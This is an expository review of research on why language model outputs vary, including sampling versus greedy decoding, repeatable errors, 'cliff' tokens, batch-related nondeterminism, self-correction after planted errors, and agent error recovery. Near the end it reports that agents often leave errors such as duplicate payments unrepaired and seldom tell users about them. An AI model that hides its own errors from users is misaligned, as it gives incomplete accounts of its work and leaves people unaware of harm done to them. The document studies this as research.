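Some hidden changes are minor. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read 11,020 written comments three times and predicted the rating each writer would give. The overall distribution of ratings was almost identical each time, although only 80.9% of the comments got the same rating on all three runs. Nearly all the others differed by one point.

Some changes have causes other than random draws. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), researchers sent a model the same requests in a different order. About 6% of answers to a set of mathematics problems changed between right and wrong, but fewer than 0.5% of answers to MMLU questions did. The changes disappeared when the researchers used software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on which requests it handles together. Rewording a question can also change whether the answer is right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same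 Question, Different Answers*, found that rewording typically moved overall accuracy by 5 points or less, while the answers to up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong. They decoded deterministically, so their result concerns sensitivity to the prompt, not chance in the choice of tokens.

### The case for variability

Joshi and colleagues go further in *Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026) and argue that variation is valuable. They say a model's real output is its distribution of answers, and that forcing it to give one fixed answer hides both what it can do and where it fails. They compared greedy decoding with sampling on four language tasks, including judging whether a review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. For each of 17 models, they measured how much accuracy remained after they reworded or otherwise altered the questions. For sampling, each model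 answered ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the majority answer counted.

Sampling did better than greedy decoding for almost every model and task. Claude, for example, kept between 85% and 91% of its accuracy with sampling and between 79% and 82% with greedy decoding. But this compares a vote over ten sampled answers with a single greedy answer. Much of the benefit may come from the vote, which a person who reads only one sampled answer doesn't get.

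Joshi and colleagues don't say that variation is safe. They object to fixed outputs mainly because a test with a single deterministic answer can miss rare but dangerous ones. They also accept that determinism helps in finding bugs, and they want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty, not rounding errors in the hardware. They prefer "distributional reproducibility", in which individual answers may differ but the frequency of each kind of answer stays the same. The averaging argument also depends on this stability, because a 10% risk is not reassuring if it rises to 30% when the company updates its software.

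Research on repetitive output gives another reason to value variation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) covers more than 70 models and concludes that each tends to repeat itself on open-ended requests and that different models give similar answers. Researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the responses fell into just two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much this proves. The original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, and any two metaphors about time are more alike than a metaphor and an answer about something else. It also had no human answers for comparison, and people might repeat themselves just as much.

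Other evidence suggests the problem is at least partly real. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 models ten times on each trial of 258 psychology experiments. Repeated answers from the same model varied so little that the researchers had to ask the models to describe a spread of responses instead. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites several studies that found less variety after companies trained models to be helpful and safe, though it also mentions research in which such models did better when quality was also considered. Raising the temperature may not solve this. Rios-Sialer cites research in which doing so added more incoherence than novelty.

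This view is strongest when a question has several good answers. A writer who asks twice for a metaphor about time can choose between the two results. But if a model gives two different figures for the dose of a medicine, at least one is wrong. Models may well need more variation in their ideas and less in their facts, which a single temperature setting cannot provide.

### The same risk, out of sight

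The best reply to the averaging argument accepts the arithmetic but points to the cost of not knowing which answers are doubtful.

Suppose a model is always right on 80 of 100 questions and wrong half the time on the other 20. Its error rate is 10%, so someone who asks all 100 should expect about ten wrong answers. If they have time to check 20 answers and know which questions are doubtful, they will catch every error. If they don't know and check 20 at random, they will catch about two errors and miss about eight, even though the model's error rate is the same. The averaging argument gives the chance of a wrong answer, but the harm also depends on whether anyone has a reason to check it.

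The person who bears the risk may not be the one using the model. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each graded the same 23 students' homework five times. With GPT-5, which did not allow a temperature below 1, only 13% of the students got the same total every time, and one student's totals differed by 5 points. With GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, 65.2% got the same total every time, and the largest difference was one point. A teacher who looked at the class average might see little wrong, and a student who receives one grade can't know that another run would have given a different one.

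Alam makes a similar point about the financing documents, where a different answer can change how a company is divided among its owners. If two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, but "nothing marks which". A person who asked only once would not see the disagreement.

None of this makes single tokens a special danger. Uncertainty is just as hard to see in an answer from a model that drifts as in one from a model that forks, and a reader who could see the odds for each question would not need to know which kind of model had produced them. Those who regard forks as ordinary variation can add that asking again can reveal an error that varies between runs, but not one that recurs every time.

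## The view that repeatable errors are the greater danger

If a model gives the wrong dose of a medicine on one run in ten, someone who asks four times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing different doses. If it gives the same wrong dose on every run, all four answers match, which makes the mistake look more trustworthy. A colleague who checks with the same model will get the same wrong dose, and so will a majority vote over many runs. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the wrong answer is already the most probable one.

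This is an argument about how people discover errors. If two models have the same error rate, a reader who asks one question faces the same risk from either. The models differ when the reader tries to check the answer.

### How often errors repeat

Larger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they still make seem more likely to repeat. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error *self-consistent* if a model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all had the same meaning. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

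Checking whether the answers agree doesn't help detect such errors. *Semantic entropy*, a popular check, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Tan and colleagues measured how often it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow largely from the definition of self-consistent errors, which are chosen because the sampled answers agree, leaving no disagreement to detect.

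Fifteen matching answers don't prove that an error occurs on every run, because answers vary less at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Suppose a wrong answer depends on one token that has a probability of 80% at temperature 1, and the only alternative has 20%. At 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 94%, and there is about a 40% chance that all 15 samples contain it. The error would count as self-consistent, although a user at temperature 1 would avoid it on one run in five.

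Training a model to follow instructions may make its errors more repeatable. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), 68.4% of the confident errors in models with this training were identical across ten samples at a temperature of 0.7. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 on the models before the training and 0.51 after it. The 68.4% figure excludes less confident errors, which would presumably vary more.

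Errors can also gather on the same questions without any of them being certain to recur. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, researchers prepared two sets of documents for each question and calculated a risk ratio:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\Pr(\text{second answer wrong} \mid \text{first wrong})}{\Pr(\text{second answer wrong} \mid \text{first right})}$$

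A ratio of 1 would mean the two errors are independent. The ratio was 10.7 for Google's Gemini, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a model from the French company Mistral. The researchers concluded that most errors came from consistent false beliefs rather than chance.

That doesn't follow from the ratio alone. The model in the earlier example is always right on 80 questions out of 100 and wrong half the time on the other 20. Its second answer is wrong 50% of the time after a wrong first answer, but only 5.6% of the time after a right one, because most right answers come from the easy questions. The ratio is 9, even though every error comes from a 50/50 guess. Telling false beliefs from guesses requires knowing how often the second answer is wrong after a wrong first answer, and whether it is wrong in the same way.

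A second model may reveal an error that repeating the question to the first model doesn't. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Repeatable errors can be easier for developers to fix than random ones. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building systems that process text, calls systematic errors the most productive to work on. If a system always misses a term because its dictionary lacks it, adding one entry corrects every case. Random errors have no common cause, so the guide advises developers to document them and decide whether the remaining error rate is acceptable. It places facts invented by language models in neither group. Developers also have to find an error before they can fix it, usually by comparing the output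 with a known correct answer, which a person asking for advice doesn't have.

### Critical and pivotal tokens

If some errors recur and others depend on chance, the tokens where answers go wrong might distinguish the two kinds. Researchers have looked for these tokens mainly in mathematics, where software can check the final answers of thousands of rollouts.

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 200 wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B, half to GSM8K problems and half to harder competition problems from MATH. They sampled 64 continuations from every token. They defined the *critical token* as the first one after which no continuation reached the right answer and the success rate stayed below 5% for the rest of the solution. In one solution, the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made the continuations much more likely to succeed.

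Lin and colleagues found a token that met both conditions in 199 of the 200 solutions. This is less striking than it sounds, because every wrong solution ends with a success probability of zero, so there must be some point from which the rollouts almost always fail, even if the probability fell gradually before it. A replacement test gave better evidence. When they banned the critical token and made the model pick another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and more than 90% of the problems were solved at least once in 64 attempts.

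In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, the critical token differed from the error that human annotators had marked. In the MATH solutions, it came before the marked error more often than after it.

Microsoft used a related idea to train its Phi-4 model. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) looked for *pivotal tokens*, which raise or lower the probability of success by at least a chosen amount, 0.2 in their illustration. To save computation, they compared the probability at the beginning and end of a passage, split the passage in two if it differed enough, and repeated this until they reached single tokens. The search can miss a rise and a fall that cancel out within a passage. They trained Phi-4 to prefer tokens that raised the probability of success over tokens that lowered it.

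Pivotal tokens were often not mistakes either. In one example, the model could clear the fractions from an equation in two equally valid ways, but it was more likely to reach the correct answer after one of them.

A solution by GPT-4o shows that random sampling can help as well as harm. The model began with a 31% chance of solving the problem. It then sampled "negative", a token that had a probability of only 31% but made success likely. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would have missed it and chosen "product", at 66%. Later the model sampled "a", at 12%, which put the solution at risk again. Greedy decoding would have avoided that token and chosen "b", at 88%.

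### The cliff-token study

With a fixed threshold such as 0.2, some apparent drops are only errors in the estimates. Ko and colleagues tried to allow for this when they defined cliff tokens. They studied three Qwen3 models, three Llama 3 models and Google's Gemma-3-4B, none larger than 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 problems. These were 100 problems from GSM1K (a newer set of school-level problems like those in GSM8K), 100 from MATH500 (a selection from MATH) and all 30 from AIME 2025 (a difficult American competition). They then sampled 64 rollouts after every token, which took about 4,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

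Let $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$ be the measured success rates before and after token $t$. The token is a cliff if

$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 95% level. The threshold is about 0.23 for a fall from 0.80 to either 0.50 or 0.60, so only the fall to 0.50 counts as a cliff. Across all possible values, the threshold ranges from 0.18 to 0.24 and is lowest when the success rates are near zero or one.

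By this rule, 358 of the 1,610 solutions contained at least one cliff, for a total of 709. Most cliffs were modest, since raising the 0.1 in the formula to 0.2 left 202 and raising it to 0.4 left 80.

Ko and colleagues then sampled new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff in each solution. For Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to GSM1K problems, 60% of the new attempts from just before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from just after it. The model could choose the cliff token again when it started from before the cliff, so the 60% includes some attempts that did. There were only 21 such solutions, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved all of them at least once from just before the cliff and 86% of them from just after it.

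A cliff makes a correct answer less likely but still possible. Of the 358 solutions with a cliff, 116 (32.4%) still ended with the right answer. The share was 51.5% for Qwen3-8B and 23.2% for Llama-3.2-1B. These solutions need not contain a correction, because some chance of success usually remains after a cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, new attempts from just after the first cliff succeeded 32% of the time on average, counting right and wrong solutions together. Of the 31 original solutions with a cliff, 10 (also 32%) ended correctly.

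### Three types of cliff

Ko and colleagues sorted the cliffs by how the model selected the token. At a *deterministic* cliff, the model picked its most likely token, which had a probability of more than 99%. At an *uncertain* cliff, it also picked its most likely token, but other tokens had a real chance. At a *sampled-off* cliff, random sampling picked a less likely token.

The table gives the share of each type. The last column is the average difference in success between new rollouts started just before the first cliff and those started just after it, calculated from the study's results for right and wrong solutions.

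| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Average drop in new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 15 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 8 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 26 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 24 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 26 points |
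| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 13 points |

In both model families with several sizes, larger models have a higher share of deterministic cliffs and a lower share of sampled-off cliffs. Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less through unlucky draws and more through tokens they are nearly certain to write. If so, errors would become harder to expose by asking again as models improve, as people who hold this section's view expect.

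However, a token with probability $p$ can lower the success probability by at most $1-p$, so a near-certain token can't cause a large drop. With $p$ above 0.99, the true drop is less than one percentage point, yet a cliff requires a measured drop of at least 18 points. Top-p sampling at these settings should reduce the true drop to zero, because it removes every alternative to such a likely token. The 207 or so deterministic cliffs therefore look like estimation errors.

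The recorded probabilities may sometimes have been wrong. Six other cliffs were tokens with a probability of 1% or less at steps where another token had nearly all the probability, and the settings should have made such draws impossible. But the recorded probabilities would have to be wrong often to explain 207 cliffs.

The threshold can still produce false cliffs because the researchers applied it to every token of every solution. If the true chance of success stays at 50%, two sets of 64 rollouts will differ enough to produce a false cliff about once every 300 tokens. A long competition solution can run to thousands of tokens, so at that rate it could contain several.

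The new rollouts support the same conclusion. They don't share the errors of the original estimates, so a false cliff should disappear when researchers measure it again. The average drop was between 24 and 26 points for the Llama models, which had few deterministic cliffs, and only 8 points for Qwen3-8B, which had the largest share of them. For Qwen3-4B's wrong solutions to GSM1K problems, the success rate was 38% before the cliff and 36% after it, though there were only four such solutions.

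A rough estimate of the number of false cliffs can start from near-certain tokens, which accounted for 69% of the tokens Qwen3-8B wrote and 46 of its 96 cliffs. If those 46 are all false alarms, and false alarms are equally likely at every kind of token, the model had about 67 in total, or roughly two-thirds of its cliffs. The same calculation gives about a third for Llama-3.1-8B and an eighth for Llama-3.2-1B. The apparent effect of size may therefore come mostly from a rising share of false alarms, perhaps because larger models use more tokens on long problems that they solve only some of the time.

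Two further experiments by Ko and colleagues fit either explanation. At 44 of the 46 deterministic cliffs in Qwen3-8B's solutions, the smaller Qwen3-0.6B would have written the same token. The researchers attribute this to a bias shared by the model family. But two related models would probably agree at almost any near-certain token, such as the second half of a long word, and the researchers did not compare the cliffs with such ordinary tokens.

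In the other experiment, they trained models to lower the probability of individual cliff tokens. Training on uncertain cliffs raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 82.2% to 84.6%, and training on sampled-off cliffs raised it to 83.1%. Training on deterministic cliffs left the score almost unchanged, at 82.1%. The researchers' explanation is that the model's near-certainty was hard to shift, but the score would also have stayed the same if those tokens had never done any harm.

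### Where repeatable errors come from

A model can still be nearly certain of a wrong token, but the success probability then barely falls when the model writes it. In the head-of-state example, suppose the model gives "2021" a probability of 99.5%. Before it writes the year, the chance of ending with King Charles is about 5.5%, and afterwards it is 5%. The year is the mistake, but no cliff appears because the model was already very likely to make it.

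Solutions with errors that recur on every run should therefore have a low chance of success from the start, and Ko and colleagues found many solutions like this. In 52.5% of Llama-3.2-1B's wrong solutions, the success rate never reached 0.18, which was too low to fall far enough for a cliff. In all 30 of the model's solutions to AIME problems, the rate stayed below 0.05. Their method records only whether an answer is right, so it can't show whether such a model would repeat one wrong answer or give a different one each time.

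To find a repeatable mistake, researchers have to ask what would have happened after a different token, however unlikely the model was to write one, as Lin and colleagues do in their replacement test. The comparison by Tan and colleagues is the best evidence that repeatable errors persist in larger models, and it doesn't depend on finding the responsible token.

### Why temperature zero still varies

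To remove chance from answers, developers can use greedy decoding where their model still allows it, but in practice the output may vary even then. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced the main cause to the way servers handle several users' requests at once.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

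A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the model adds numbers. The same batch gives the same result each time, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so to them the result can seem to change at random.

The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at a probability of 50.0% or "butter" at 49.9%. A rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then change too. In principle, such a reversal could turn a refusal into compliance.

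Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". This first difference did no harm, since Queens is part of New York City and both answers are true.

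The company rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first fixed version took 55 and an improved one took 42.

*Exact on Paper* found that small arithmetic differences affected whether about 6% of its mathematics answers were right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) saw a smaller effect in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*. They ran GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-4B and two configurations of Qwen3-8B twice with greedy decoding on 6,596 wordings of 902 GSM8K problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of results changed between right and wrong, about equally in each direction, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

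Even a 2% rate of change can affect a sizable share of a model's wrong answers. The median accuracy on these problems was about 94% among the models in the study, which leaves about 6% of answers wrong. At that accuracy, a model with a 2% rate of change would correct its answers to about 1% of the problems on a second run, or about one in six of those it first got wrong. Greedy decoding on ordinary servers therefore makes most errors repeatable, but not all.

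### What greedy decoding avoids and what it makes permanent

Greedy decoding avoids sampled-off cliffs because it always picks the model's top choice. When Ko and colleagues replaced 17 of these cliff tokens in Qwen3-8B's solutions with the top choice, the chance of success rose in 15 cases, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in one.

Uncertain cliffs become permanent when the model always picks its top choice. In the head-of-state example, if "2021" is the top choice, the model keeps giving the wrong year. Rounding effects may still change the token in a near tie, but software that removes them makes the output repeatable without making it any more likely to be right.

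Neither a lower temperature nor exact arithmetic will change a token that the model is almost certain to write, even if that token is a mistake.

In the cliff study, the share of cliffs where the model had picked its top choice ranged from 38% in Llama-3.2-1B to 82% in Qwen3-8B. Taken at face value, this means greedy decoding would help Qwen3-8B little, but if the estimate of false alarms above is roughly right, about half of that model's real cliffs came from tokens that weren't its top choice, as did about three-quarters of Llama-3.1-8B's. Avoiding those cliffs doesn't guarantee a better answer, because a greedy solution would diverge from the sampled one at the first token that wasn't the top choice and could then meet other cliffs. Greedy decoding would also miss lucky draws like GPT-4o's "negative".

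Rewording a question may still help a user detect an error that greedy decoding repeats every time. Faghih and colleagues tested each problem in about seven wordings with the same meaning. Of the GSM8K problems that the median model got wrong in the original wording, it got 64% right in at least one other wording and 28% right in most of the others. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 56% and 13%.

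## Whether a wrong turn is corrected before it does harm

A wrong token does no harm if the model later corrects it. In the head-of-state example, 5% of the runs that began with "2021" still ended with King Charles. The success probability after a token includes such corrections, because it depends on how the runs end. If a model is better at correcting itself, fewer of its wrong tokens become harmful forks.

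If each token had a 1% chance of ruining the answer for good, fewer than 1% of 500-token answers would be right. Long answers are right more often than that, so either most tokens don't matter much, or models repair many of their mistakes.

### Planting an error

To measure self-correction, researchers plant an error in a half-finished answer and let a model continue from it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of solutions to mathematics problems. Another model then made a change, such as moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and the original model finished the solution. In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered text used 1.5, which gives $15, but Llama-3.3-70B then wrote that the figure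 in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

Most of the models usually failed to correct a planted error. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.4% to 43.1% when an error was planted, and the three smallest models fell from around 90% to between 9% and 12%. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%.

Four other studies used variations of this method. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of GSM8K solutions containing one of five flaws. Arithmetic errors, such as 9 × 4 = 15, did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. Skipped steps, irrelevant details and a false claim about what the problem's author thinks each lowered it by less than 3 points. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in three models' correct solutions and counted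 how often the final answer became wrong.

The remaining two studies looked only at reasoning models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine models partway through their reasoning. The seven kinds of interruption included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) put a wrong result into the first step of the reasoning.

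| Study | Models | Planted error and its position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Seven, with 7 to 671 billion parameters | A changed number, operator or phrase in the first 100 tokens | 9% to 89% of GSM8K answers right, down from 88% to 96% |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | 13, from a 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.2 | A wrong sum in the opening steps | 22% to 99% of answers right, compared with 80% to 99% |
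| Jia and Mu | Three, with 7 to 9 billion parameters | An altered step 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through | The answer became wrong in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and task |
| von Recum and colleagues | Nine reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | A wrong step or other interruption 10% to 90% of the way through | Most models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of eight attempts |
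| Liao and colleagues | Two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters | A wrong result in the first step | 28.5% and 37.0% of answers right, compared with 94.8% and 71.4% after a correct first step |

Corrections also require extra text, which takes time and money. In eight of the nine models that von Recum and colleagues tested, a wrong step made the reasoning between 9% and 32% longer. Part of the increase came from the interruption itself. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, wrote 16% more after a wrong step from another model and 8% more after a correct one. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after either, so the error can't have been the reason. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened every model's reasoning more than a wrong step did, by between 53% and 665%.

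In the study by Liao and colleagues, the wrong first step made one model's output 18% longer and the other's 2% longer. Most of those longer answers were still wrong.

### Why the results differ

Three of the studies tested the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, it recovered from almost everything. In the one by Jia and Mu, the planted error spoiled only 3% to 17% of its answers. But Liao and colleagues found that it got only 28.5% of problems right after a wrong first step. The model's size and training can't explain these differences, so they must come from the tests.

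Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved. Liao and colleagues used hard competition problems, and their wrong first step was a complete solution with the result changed by 1 or 10. The correct first step used for comparison was also a nearly complete solution, so the model's 94.8% accuracy with it is probably well above its normal accuracy on these problems. The fall to 28.5% with the wrong step therefore overstates the damage from the error alone. Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark of flawed first steps, on which the largest drop among eight models was 11.4%.

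Jia and Mu think the difficulty of the task matters most. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In a random sample, human reviewers put the rate for BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. The reviewers' rate was still higher than the rates for the other two benchmarks.

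On easy problems, Gemma often seemed to reach the answer without relying on its written steps. In 94.5% of the GSM8K cases, it got the right answer without mentioning the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models also often answer correctly even though their written reasoning still contains the planted mistake. A user who checked that reasoning might reject a correct answer.

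Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because three of the studies used GSM8K and still got different results. Gemma-2-27B solved only 12.1% of the problems in Silver and colleagues' study, yet the smaller Gemma-2-9B hardly ever went wrong in Jia and Mu's. Silver and colleagues also found that models recovered a larger share of their normal accuracy on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K, possibly because 100 tokens make up a smaller part of a long solution.

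The kind of error probably accounts for some of the disagreement. One of the changes in the study by Silver and colleagues turned "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5", which a model can only detect by going back to the question, whereas it can detect an error like 9 × 4 = 15 from the calculation alone. Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator, which may have left the correct result in the same step for the model to use. Their own results also varied with the kind of error. In a multi-step arithmetic task, a changed number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, but a misleading statement did so 18.6% of the time.

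Larger models usually recover better. In *Fragile Thoughts*, a wrong sum cut accuracy from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B, from 98% to 69% for Ministral 8B, and from 97% to 89% for Mistral Large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% without the error and 99% with it. When von Recum and colleagues had models continue one another's interrupted reasoning, recovery depended much more on the model that continued the text than on the one that began it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% to 99% of problems whichever model had written the beginning, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered on 65% to 68%.

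Training in long reasoning seems to help as well. In the study by Silver and colleagues, an early version of QwQ-32B solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems after a planted error, while two ordinary models with more than twice as many parameters solved 42% and 43%. But QwQ solved only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that the model's self-checking depends on a familiar style of writing.

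Von Recum and colleagues found that after an interruption, models tended to write doubtful remarks such as "Wait", often just before a correction. When the researchers reworded the reasoning to read more smoothly but kept its meaning, the share of doubtful sentences fell from about 15% to 8%, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any planted error. Inserting "Wait" after a wrong step raised the recovery rate by less than one percentage point, but inserting it after the text had shifted to an unrelated subject raised the rate by up to 20.5 points.

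Early errors are more likely than late ones to lead to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu found that an altered step led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases when it came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% at halfway and 22.5% at three-quarters. This is partly because more steps follow an early error and can build on it.

### Errors that models make themselves

The main limitation of these studies is that the planted errors are not tokens the model would have sampled. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their test artificially easy. They suggest planting wrong continuations to which the model assigns a high probability, but they couldn't do this because they had no access to the token probabilities.

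The difference matters because a model that considers an error likely may lack the knowledge to correct it. GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia" because that name had a high probability, and it would have had to check the name against the same faulty knowledge. By contrast, most of the planted errors were in problems the model could already solve. The recovery rates in these studies are therefore probably higher than the rates for real forks, although the planted errors may also be more serious than many of a model's ordinary errors.

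There is less evidence about errors that models make themselves. In the cliff-token study, about a third of solutions with a measured cliff still ended correctly. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each competition problem, cut each one off after the first step and made the model answer immediately. When this early answer was wrong, the full solution was right 40 percentage points less often on average. The gap was 43 points for the hardest group of problems and 33 for the easiest, so differences in difficulty don't explain most of it. But part of the gap may come from early answers that were wrong only because the first step was unfinished.

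### When the wrong turn is an action

A correction in the last line of a written answer comes in time if the user reads that far before acting. An AI agent, however, may send an email, buy a ticket or delete a file before it corrects itself.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recorded runs for errors that agents made without interference. The agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. The rate for desktop tasks was 45.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they corrected every error. They completed it in 18.0% of the runs in which they corrected only some errors, which was no better than the 20.6% for runs in which they corrected none.

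Some of these errors were easy to undo. In one web task, the agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied errors that had changed something but could still be repaired. They saved 129 situations just after an agent had made such an error, then had 12 models take over. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% when given a repair plan.

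These rates are lower partly because full recovery required the agent to correct the error, finish the task and, where there was a user, tell them what had happened. Another reason is that some errors could not be fixed. The researchers proved this for 15 errors and found a working fix for 57. They did not know whether the other 57 could be fixed.

An agent may not notice its error because the software returns a success message, as it does when the agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line. An agent can also complete its task without repairing the damage. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. Agents often don't tell users about the error. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol mentioned it in 74% of its customer-service runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%.

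Dokme and colleagues also looked for the point when an error became impossible to undo. In the nine cases where they could identify it exactly, it came when the agent took the wrong action. Better self-correction would not have helped in those cases, because the agent had no chance to go back.

Repeating an action can also cause harm. *UndoBench* (Dokme et al., 2026) tests agents with faults that hide the confirmation of a completed action. An agent that doesn't see that a payment went through might pay again. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but with a fault they completed only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. The recovery rate was 42.8% with simple retries and 53.5% with idempotency, a safeguard that prevents a repeated request from having any further effect. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) concludes that current computer-operating agents lack both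 the tendency and the ability to recover on their own.

### How consistently agents succeed

Acting correctly every time matters more if agents can't always undo their errors. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

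By their measure of outcome consistency, $(2\hat p-1)^2$, a task with four successes out of five scores

$$(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$$

and one with three scores only 0.04.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' website for these results, lists average scores between 0.55 and 0.87. A score of 0.87 could mean that an agent had the same outcome on all five runs for 80% of tasks, and on four of the five runs for the other 20%. At 0.55, about 70% of tasks would have one run that differed from the rest. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but had the fifth-highest score, 0.80, because it usually failed. The scores also slightly overstate the consistency of inconsistent agents. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score zero, but with only five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

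An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task on which the five runs had different outcomes. *New Paper*, a blog post about that version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported scores between 30% and 75% for 14 models. Because of the error, these scores are in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome, so even the most consistent agent had mixed results on about a quarter of tasks.

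Newer models were more accurate but not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

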